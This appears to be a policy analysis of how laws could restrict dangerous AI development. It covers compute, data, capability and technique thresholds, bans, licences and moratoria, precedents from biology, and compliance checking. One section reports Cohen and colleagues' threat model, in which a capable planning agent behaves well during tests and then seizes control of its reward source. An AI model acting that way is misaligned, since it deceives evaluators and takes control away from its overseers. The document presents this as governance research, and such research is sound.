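California's line is 10²⁶ operations, and New York and Illinois adopted the same figure. In California's law and the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). The EU treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Someone who retrained a 3 × 10²⁵ model on hazardous data with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of the original, would not take on a developer's duties under that rule.

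Campaigners for international agreements disagree far more about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which include thresholds. Those for an outright ban range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. The lowest would forbid repeating the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶, would still be allowed under the highest.

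Compute measures the effort that went into a model, and only indirectly what the model can do. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP probably catches the video generators Sora and Veo, which are not generally regarded as a route to biological weapons. It misses specialised biological models altogether, since Epoch AI searched for any above the threshold and found none. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore recommends compute mainly as a first filter for models that need a closer look. Such a filter suits a general regime with mild duties, but it is a poor basis for a ban, because the project would be stopped before anyone took the closer look.

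### Training data

The best-known rule based on the type of training data comes from President Biden's executive order on AI, in the Federal Register (2023). Developers had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the threshold was 10²³ for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". The order prohibited nothing, and the Secretary of Commerce was to replace both figures with better technical conditions. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists it as defunct.

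Lowering the threshold a thousandfold meant the rule could apply to small teams. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, a hundred of them could complete 10²³ operations in about a month.

A developer knows what data it plans to use, so this trigger also works before training starts. The problem is words like "primarily". Suppose a company trains a general model with 10²⁵ operations and devotes 1 percent of them to viral genomes. The model gets 10²³ operations of biological training, which is the order's threshold for specialised models, but biology is nowhere near its primary subject. The order's wording also covered a model of wheat genes as fully as a model of influenza. A list of especially hazardous data would distinguish those two models better than the word "biological" does.

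An inspector can't easily determine what data a model was trained on by examining the finished model, so enforcement depends on records, staff who report violations, or control over the data itself. The EU avoids this problem by treating data as one factor among several. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, it may consider inputs and outputs such as biological sequences, according to the annex on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

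### Measured capability

If a law is meant to keep people from getting help with a weapon, the most direct trigger is whether a model can provide that help. To test this, evaluators can give the model questions that experts find hard, compare novices who have the model with novices who don't, or let it attempt a whole task with suitable tools. A capability trigger covers dangerous models and exempts harmless ones, regardless of their size.

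EU law already defines systemic risk by capability. A model meets the criterion if it matches the most advanced models, and compute only creates a presumption that it does. Because the criterion compares models with each other, it doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous. The European Commission (2025) has published outside studies on how to measure such capabilities and how to decide when a modified model behaves differently enough to count as new.

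Defining a prohibited capability in law is hard. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says a red line should be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere. It admits that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and knowledge. For example, a paragraph that is useless to a novice may solve the one problem a trained virologist was stuck on.

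Test results also depend on who does the testing. An evaluator who gives the model better tools, more attempts or a little extra training may find an ability that another evaluator missed, and a company that doesn't want to cross a line has an incentive to test less thoroughly. A workable law would have to specify the test, the tools and the amount of effort, and be updated often. Even then, a model has to be at least partly trained before it can be tested, so the rule can require a developer to stop at a checkpoint but can't keep it from starting.

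### Technique

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed the most ambitious technique trigger in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024). They want governments to prohibit sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", programs designed to prefer whichever plan better serves a goal over a long period. Their main example is a long-horizon reinforcement learning agent, which tries actions and learns to choose those that bring the most reward in the long run.

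People who train such an agent steer it with reward, which they can withhold if it misbehaves. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable enough agent could get more reward by seizing control of the reward's source and preventing anyone from interfering than by doing what people want. A safety test can't rule this out, because the agent may recognise the test and behave well until it is over, and a test that gave it a real chance of taking control would itself be dangerous. Since nobody could then make a convincing safety case, Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't build these agents, and that governments should control the resources needed to build them.

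By the same argument, regulators can't use a test to find out which agents are "sufficiently capable". Cohen and colleagues propose that regulators list dangerous capabilities, estimate the resources that could produce an agent with them, and prohibit agents built with those resources. The proposal therefore combines a technique with a resource threshold. It is deliberately cautious, because an agent counts as dangerous if it might have the capabilities, even if no one has observed them.

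Developers usually know which technique they are using, so a rule against it can be applied before training. But techniques change, which is why Schuett rates the flexibility of such definitions as unknown. In 2024 it was fairly easy to distinguish a long-term planner from a language model that had mostly learned to imitate human writing. Companies now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models further on tasks with many steps. The ban might cover most leading models if "long-term" meant a few hours of work, and none if it meant years. A developer could also avoid the definition by putting an ordinary language model in a loop where it writes, checks and revises its own plans. The rule would cover that system only if it described the whole arrangement and not just the training method.

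The case for the ban also depends on a prediction about how very capable agents would behave. People who doubt the prediction will think the ban covers far too much, since long-term planners could do useful work such as running warehouses or power grids. But if the prediction is right, an agent the ban missed might be impossible to stop, which is a reason to accept banning many harmless ones.

### Intended use

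Intended use is the easiest trigger to defend when the harm comes from how a system is used. The EU AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems meant for listed purposes, such as choosing between job applicants. Officials determine the purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The listed purposes still need a lot of explanation, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) tries to provide.

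A rule triggered by intended use rightly treats identical models differently if only one was built for a harmful purpose. It is much less effective when a model's capability can later be put to another use. The drug-design program MegaSyn had a legitimate use until two researchers reversed one part of its scoring. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and a developer with a harmful purpose can declare a different one.

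### The developer's size

A company's size is simple to check from its accounts. California's threshold is $500 million in revenue for the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. An earlier draft of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Illinois also uses $500 million. New York adopted the same figure in place of a definition based on compute, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

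A revenue threshold spares small companies the paperwork and selects the firms most able to pay for audits and security staff, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no sales would avoid the heavier duties even if it trained the world's most capable model. A federal bill, HR 9925, partly addresses this by also counting what companies spend on AI. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it took in more than $50 million and spent $1 billion or more on developing AI. Because both conditions must be met, the laboratory with no sales would still be exempt.

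The number of users is another measure of size. The EU presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered businesses use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure reach, and gives biased models as an example of a risk that grows with it. Reach is a sensible trigger for that kind of harm, but it is nearly irrelevant to a pathogen, since one user may be enough to cause the harm. For high-risk zones, size is best used to decide how much paperwork a developer owes, not whether the zone's rules apply to it.

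### How thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 publicly available models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as of April 2025, and two above 10²⁶. They expected 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, Epoch AI (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

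It is uncertain how many models are actually above each threshold. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* put the number above 10²⁶ at "a handful". Either growth has been slower than projected or companies no longer disclose enough for anyone to count. Epoch AI's public list of models above the EU's threshold has 33 entries, with hardly any from after mid-2025, so the true number is now considerably higher.

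The EU has had trouble keeping its threshold up to date. Under the article reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

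Kumar and Manning examined a moving threshold as an alternative. If the law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, it would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year by their median forecast, which would keep a regulator's workload manageable. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so a model at the frontier would fall below the threshold after roughly 17 months. But a model that can help build a weapon doesn't become safer because somebody else trains a larger one, so a moving threshold is unsuitable for a zone based on absolute danger.

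Technical progress is a reason to lower the compute threshold for such a zone. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, so a threshold left at 10²⁶ would be 27 times too high. Critics of the EU's threshold mostly complain that it catches too many models, and want to raise it. Raising that threshold and lowering this one can both be right, because a general regime for the most advanced developers and a ban on a dangerous capability have different aims, and a single number will be wrong for at least one of them.

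Distillation makes the problem worse, because a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers and give it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's act, as the National Law Review described it before the 2026 amendment passed, counted distilled models as frontier models. California's definition adds up the compute from the developer's own training and later modifications but doesn't mention distillation.

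Developers can also improve a model's performance by using more computing power when someone runs it, for example by letting it reason for longer or having it produce a hundred answers and pick the best. This adds nothing to the training total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that techniques which improve a model while reducing training compute could allow companies to avoid the EU's additional duties. Running models is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a task that cost $1,000 would cost between about $1 and $111 a year later.

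Someone therefore has to be able to change the threshold quickly. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold through secondary legislation. California's legislators removed a power that would have let the Attorney General adjust a definition, so the state's annual review can only lead to a recommendation. The federal bill would allow an official to raise its thresholds by rule and would require a review at least every two years, but the bill's summary mentions no power to lower them, which a high-risk zone would need.

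### Two precedents from chemistry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, uses a "general purpose criterion" to prevent people from evading the rules by slightly altering a chemical. The treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. Toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, research or protection against chemical weapons, and their types and quantities fit that purpose.

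Water companies legally use large amounts of chlorine, but the same chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty also lists particular chemicals to determine what countries must declare and open to inspection, but its ban covers unlisted chemicals too. The lists did not include Novichok nerve agents when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Using it as a weapon was already illegal, and member states added Novichok agents to the lists the next year.

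An AI law could copy this structure. It could forbid any model able to give substantial help with a biological weapon, except for stated purposes such as vaccine research, and keep a separate list of models and datasets for routine inspection. The criterion would cover methods invented after the law passed. In chemistry, quantity is good evidence of purpose, but software has no close equivalent. Ten tonnes of nerve agent is far more than a laboratory needs to test gas masks, whereas a single copy of a model is enough for either vaccine research or murder. Officials would need other evidence, such as who can use the model, whether its developer checks users' identities, and whether the weights are open.

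American drug control uses a more mechanical rule. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used to ban variants of the opioid fentanyl one at a time. Illicit chemists would change a small part of the molecule and sell the result until the DEA banned it too. A 1986 law already covered drugs "substantially similar" to banned ones, but prosecutors had to prove the similarity in each case. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned the whole class. Its order describes five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, such as replacing one ring of atoms with another, and covers any substance that results from one or more of them. Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025.

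A chemist can apply the fentanyl definition, which is based on chemical structure, to a compound that has never existed before. But structure is only a rough guide to effect, so the definition covers too much. Researchers objected that the class included large numbers of untested substances, some of which might be harmless or even useful as treatments for overdoses. The definition also misses some powerful opioids, such as nitazenes, which have a different structure and which dealers have sold.

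The closest equivalent for AI would be a law that restricts both a model and any descendants made by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model or distilling its answers. Like the fentanyl rule, this would stop people from evading the law through small changes, and it would sometimes restrict a descendant that had lost the dangerous ability. It wouldn't cover a model built independently.

### Ten projects sorted four ways

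An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a government wants strict rules for models that would substantially help someone make a virus more dangerous, and it somehow knows that five of ten projects are dangerous and the other five are harmless.

The compute trigger covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The data trigger covers models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations, the threshold in the 2023 order. The capability trigger requires every project to take a standard test and covers any model that shows the dangerous ability. The combination requires the test only if a project's model crosses the compute or data threshold or is derived from a model already in the zone. The project then enters the zone only if its model shows the ability in the test.

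| Project and training compute | Dangerous? | Compute | Data | Capability | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant, expert in virology, 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | caught | missed | caught | caught |
| General assistant, dangerous only with laboratory software, 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| Video generator, 2 × 10²⁶ | No | wrongly caught | left alone | left alone | left alone |
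| Virus-design model, 5 × 10²³ | Yes | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| Crop-gene model, 4 × 10²³ | No | left alone | wrongly caught | left alone | left alone |
| Industrial enzyme model, 2 × 10²³ | No | left alone | wrongly caught | left alone | left alone |
| Small assistant distilled from the virology expert, 5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Small virus-design model, 2 × 10²² | Yes | missed | missed | caught | missed |
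| Legal assistant, 10²⁴ | No | left alone | left alone | left alone | left alone |
| Factory-robot controller, 10²² | No | left alone | left alone | left alone | left alone |
| **Dangerous projects missed** | | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Harmless projects caught** | | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tests needed** | | 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 |

The compute trigger makes four errors, the data trigger six, the capability trigger one and the combination two. The capability trigger's good result depends on the generous assumption that officials can find and test every project. With 5,000 more projects like the legal assistant and the robot controller, it would need 5,010 tests, while the combination would still need seven. Both miss the assistant that is dangerous only with laboratory software, because the testers didn't give it any.

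The combination also misses the small virus-design model, which falls below the data line. Lowering that line to 10²² would catch it, but every biological model between the old and new lines would then need the test. A list of hazardous viral data could also catch it, with fewer tests.

A government could also drop the test and restrict everything that meets one of the combination's three entry conditions. Developers would know before training whether the rule covered their model, so the government could ban building the restricted models. This version would miss only the small virus-design model, but it would wrongly restrict the video generator and the crop and enzyme models. Compared with the full combination, it would stop one more dangerous project and three more harmless ones. If the projects within each group matter equally, dropping the test is worthwhile when missing a dangerous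 project does more than three times as much harm as stopping a harmless one.

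## Choosing the restriction and the condition for lifting it

Once lawmakers have drawn a boundary, they have to decide how to restrict projects inside it. The strictest option is a permanent ban. A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. Milder options are a licence, prescribed safeguards, and access for vetted users only.

| Restriction | What the regulator must know | Who carries the burden of proof | Main error |
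|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | That hardly any work inside the boundary is worth its risk | Anyone who wants to change the law | Stopping safe work indefinitely |
| Moratorium | The same for now, and what would justify ending it | Supporters of the restriction if it lapses on a date; developers if it lasts until they meet a condition | Stopping safe work for a time, or ending too soon |
| Licence | How to judge the evidence for each project | The developer, before training or release | Either, depending on how skilled and how cautious the reviewers are |
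| Prescribed safeguards | Which precautions work | The regulator, who must show that a developer broke the rule | Passing a dangerous project that follows every instruction |
| Vetted access | Which users are trustworthy | The user, who must show identity and purpose | Passing a malicious user, or losing the model to a thief |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the side that carries it then loses. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argue that frontier developers should carry it, because tests can't reliably rule out a dangerous ability. They also want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying capabilities appear, until adequate protections exist.

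Vetted access suits dual-use knowledge, where the risk depends largely on who is asking, but it doesn't protect developers from their own models. It is also impossible once the weights are public.

### Approval before training or release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the best-known licensing system. A company can't sell a new drug until it has run clinical trials and the agency has accepted the results. In 2024 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether such a system would suit frontier AI. Under their definition, approval regulation requires a minimum of experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results.

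The main advantage of requiring a licence is that a company must produce evidence it might otherwise never collect, and must do so before anyone gets hurt. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because the manufacturer's evidence didn't satisfy her. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries that had allowed it. Requiring a licence also removes the reward for beating competitors, which fines often fail to do.

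Carpenter and Ezell find four places where the fit with frontier AI is poor:

- The product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed compound, while developers keep updating a model and customers connect it to new tools.
- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, so it is unclear what a trial should measure.
- The harm may spread to people who never used the product.
- Several companies may share the work of training, adapting and running one model, so it isn't obvious which of them should apply.

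They don't reject approval altogether. They expect that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and recommends that governments seriously consider approval for frontier AI. Even so, it lists seven preparations needed to make approval possible, three of them urgent.

The first problem is smaller in a narrow area. *Certified Safe* reports that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. Officials could judge each device against its stated medical purpose. A specialised model for designing viral proteins is more like those devices than a general assistant is.

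Requiring a licence for release lets officials test the finished model, but by then the developer may have used it internally for months, or someone may have stolen it. Requiring a licence for training comes early enough to prevent that, but officials can only judge a plan. Officials also get more blame for approving something deadly than for delaying a useful product, because the public rarely hears about the delay. A licensing office may therefore become more cautious than the evidence warrants.

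### One activity under three rules

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Each year developers propose 100 projects of one kind, each of which would bring society $20 million of benefit. Ten of the projects are dangerous. Each of these has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $50 billion, so its expected harm is $500 million.

A ban stops all 100 projects. A licensing office turns down eight of the ten dangerous projects and, by mistake, nine of the 90 harmless ones. Prescribed safeguards let every project go ahead, cost $2 million per project and prevent 70 percent of the harm. The last column repeats the calculation for a disaster ten times as costly. All figures are in millions of dollars a year.

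| | Expected harm | Lost benefit and safeguard costs | Total cost | Total cost with a $500 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Ban | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Licence | 1,000 | 340 | 1,340 | 10,340 |
| Prescribed safeguards | 1,500 | 200 | 1,700 | 15,200 |

The licence is best against a $50 billion disaster, and the ban is best against a $500 billion one. Which of the two is better depends on what share of dangerous projects the reviewers miss. A licence is better than a ban if they miss less than about 34 percent when the disaster would cost $50 billion, or less than about 3.3 percent when it would cost $500 billion. Against the larger disaster, safeguards would have to prevent more than 96 percent of the harm to be better than a ban.

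Current tests for dangerous capabilities are probably not that accurate, which favours a ban wherever the potential disaster is very large. But the lost benefit matters too. If each project were worth $200 million, the ban would cost $20 billion a year and the licence $13.4 billion, even with the larger disaster. All these totals assume everyone obeys the rule.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, those that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance and those that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The pause was voluntary, and scientists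 appear to have observed it.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk, but that a few experiments should still wait. The precautions included physical containment, which meant safer laboratories, and biological containment, which meant using weakened microbes that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

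The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to the sealed laboratories used for the deadliest germs, and three levels of biological containment. They also banned a few kinds of experiment, such as giving bacteria the genes for potent toxins.

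NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only the lowest level of containment or were exempt. Researchers had found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. In one set of tests, they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself.

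The episode is a good precedent for a short moratorium followed by graded safeguards. It began with the few people who could do the work, it led to a meeting within eight months, and biologists could then safely test the feared harm on a small scale. AI developers can copy some of this by testing weaker models in isolation. But nobody can be sure that the result of a small-scale test of an AI system escaping human control would hold for a much more capable system.

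Asilomar also had critics, who objected that scientists were judging their own work and had left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda. The rules lasted much longer than the pause. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, while removing red tape for low-risk research. The new policy would also cover unmodified germs that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions, according to an NIH summary (2026).

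### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes a germ to give it new or stronger properties. For example, some virologists make bird flu more contagious among mammals to learn which natural mutations to watch for. After accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding that October for experiments that might reasonably be expected to make certain viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The halt covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases.

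The pause was narrow, excluding computer modelling, work on isolated genes and most monitoring of natural flu viruses, according to a set of answers that the U.S. Government (2014) published the next month. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. The final number was 21, and ten of these later received funding through exemptions, its director Francis Collins said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Because almost half the projects were exempted, the pause worked much like a licensing system.

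The pause on funding gain-of-function research was to end when the government adopted a new policy, which it hoped to do within a year but took more than three to do. An advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and made its recommendations in June 2016, according to *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* ended the pause in December 2017. By then Collins thought the 11 projects without exemptions were "probably obsolete", as Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports. A moratorium can therefore end a project permanently even if it is later lifted.

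A form of approval regulation replaced the pause. A panel at the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed proposals against eight criteria, one of which was that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told CIDRAP that some proposals would always meet this criterion, because only a dangerous experiment can show whether a particular strain could easily become contagious. The biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby would have liked the new reviews to be working before the pause ended.

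ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the department's emergency preparedness office, shows that the panel reviewed only four projects before the framework was replaced. The panel accepted two with changes and rejected the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two. The accepted projects had stopped in 2014, and NIH didn't release their funding until 2019. The panel may have reviewed so few projects because such research is rare, or because agencies referred too little of it. GAO, the federal audit office, found gaps in the policy that might let risky research go ahead without appropriate oversight.

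A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). That September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a new policy. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an odd target for a rule about pandemics.

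The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. It permanently bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a germ more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, says the policy shifts the focus from a limited list of germs to the possible consequences of the research.

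An independent body must confirm that borderline projects fall outside the ban. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work might be covered, and the body can audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for its biology research for up to five years. Purely computational work remains allowed unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

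Officials can't apply the policy's apparently firm ban without judging whether a project "could result in significant negative societal consequences". A footnote tells them to weigh those consequences against the benefit of developing medical countermeasures. The definition therefore gives officials much of the discretion they would have in granting licences. Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology objects to the ban itself. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

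NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until agencies have issued guidance and the independent body exists. In one place the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance, and in another it gives them 180, so the guidance was due in mid-November 2026 or is due in mid-January 2027. The body was due within 90 days, but in early December ASPR was still promising to provide details about it later.

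All of these policies worked mainly through funding. This gave them some reach abroad, where the pause delayed bird flu experiments by the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, but they didn't bind privately funded laboratories. Frontier AI developers are privately funded, so a similar restriction on them would need a statute.

### How long restraint lasts

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the governance researcher Matthijs Maas finds that people delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of promising technologies, although many at the time thought their development inevitable. He therefore disputes a common argument against bans, that somebody will build the technology anyway. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, but says many of them need much more analysis.

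His list is good evidence that restraint is possible, but weaker evidence about when it lasts. Because it includes only technologies that stalled, it can't show how often restraint fails. Some technologies also stall for reasons largely unrelated to restraint. Electric cars were rare for most of the twentieth century largely because their batteries were poor, and they returned when batteries improved. Companies that are leaving an AI capability alone because it is unprofitable could return to it just as quickly once that changes.

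The two biological cases suggest that a restriction holds more easily when few people can do the work and those people depend on the same funder. Biologists in 1974 also had other experiments to do while they waited, whereas a company whose whole business is building more capable models has less other work to do during a pause.

### Ending a restriction

The simplest option is to end the restriction on a fixed date. Everyone can plan around the date, and the restriction can't continue merely because officials are slow to lift it. But the restriction lapses whether or not the danger has passed, and companies can prepare in the meantime to start the forbidden work as soon as it ends. Legislators can also keep extending the restriction, as Congress did with the temporary ban on fentanyl variants before making it permanent.

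A fresh vote lets elected representatives weigh new evidence and unforeseen changes. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at local universities. It asked a panel of residents to study the question and voted early the next year to allow the work under additional safeguards. The law's default matters because, if the legislature deadlocks, it determines whether the restriction lapses or continues.

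A safety condition fits the reason for the restriction most closely, because the work resumes when the danger is under control. But a law that restricts the work only "until it is safe" leaves open which harm counts, how small its probability must be, what evidence would show this and who judges the evidence. Opponents of the technology can then reject any evidence as insufficient, and a government that wants the restriction gone can declare the work safe.

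A numerical risk limit works as a condition only if someone can check whether it has been met. Buhl and colleagues' target, for example, is a yearly chance of disaster below one in ten million. If systems run for a total of n years without a disaster, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that the yearly chance is below about 3/n. Showing that the target has been met from experience alone would therefore take about 30 million years of disaster-free operation, so developers would need some other argument that officials had agreed in advance to accept.

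A condition about the reviewers is easier to test. In the example of the 100 projects, for the larger disaster, licences became better than a ban once reviewers missed fewer than about 3.3 percent of the dangerous projects. An independent laboratory could test reviewers by secretly mixing known dangerous models with harmless ones. Licences would replace the ban once reviewers had caught 91 dangerous models in a row while rejecting no more than a tenth of the harmless ones. Reviewers who missed 3.3 percent of dangerous models would have less than a 5 percent chance of catching 91 in a row. The test would reveal little about dangers that the laboratory hadn't thought to include.

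The gain-of-function pause of 2014 instead had a procedural condition: it ended when a policy was adopted. The government could meet that condition without making any experiment safer, and it could miss its target by two years while only the researchers suffered from the delay. Bengio and colleagues propose rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Such rules can change without a new law, but slow progress doesn't make an existing dangerous model safe.

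A statute can combine these endings. If a mistake would be irreversible, the restriction could stay in force by default until developers meet a published test, with a compulsory vote every two years on whether the test is still right. If the harm could be undone, the restriction could lapse on a fixed date unless its supporters win a vote to renew it.

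## Checking compliance, at home and abroad

A restriction on AI development works only if someone can find out who is breaking it. How hard that is depends mostly on how much computing power the forbidden work needs. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that satellites can photograph and power companies have to supply. Training a small model takes only a few machines in an ordinary server room, which are harder to detect.

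### What inspectors can see

The table estimates what it takes to finish a training run in 100 days on Nvidia's H100 chips. It assumes that the chips achieve 40 percent of their full speed and that each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| Training compute | Law that uses this threshold | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | California, New York and Illinois | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
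| 10²⁵ | EU, for systemic risk | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²³ | Revoked US order of 2023, for biological models | 29 | 40 kilowatts |

The largest of these runs uses about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes, so an inspector could hardly miss it. The smallest uses about as much as 30 homes, and nothing outside the building would show its purpose. A government can therefore enforce limits on very large models by tracking chips, but it needs other methods for small specialised ones.

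Chip sales are also fairly visible. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and machinery. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. But smuggled chips lack the usual sales records, and a state may refuse to let foreigners count the chips in its military data centres.

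Knowing where a data centre is doesn't show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or running a finished one for customers (inference). Changes to open-weight models are even harder to detect, because anyone with a copy can retrain it privately with far less compute than its developer used. A new algorithm that reduces the compute needed for training may exist only in a researcher's notes until someone uses it.

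### Reports, monitored chips and whistleblowers

The simplest way to check compliance is to make data centre operators report, since they know who rents their chips, how many and for how long. The 2023 executive order required companies to report any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, such a cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in about a month. A cluster a tenth of that size, which nobody had to report, would need less than ten months. A reporting duty meant to catch forbidden training runs has to cover much smaller clusters than the order did.

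Monitoring the chips would show whether the reports were true. Barnett recommends that new chips work only if they can securely confirm their location, since an owner could switch off an optional check. Other mechanisms would distinguish training from inference without revealing everything a customer does. These are still mostly prototypes, and they would have to withstand governments' attempts to defeat them. If states didn't trust the monitoring, they could switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, but they would lose the benefits of the AI they already had.

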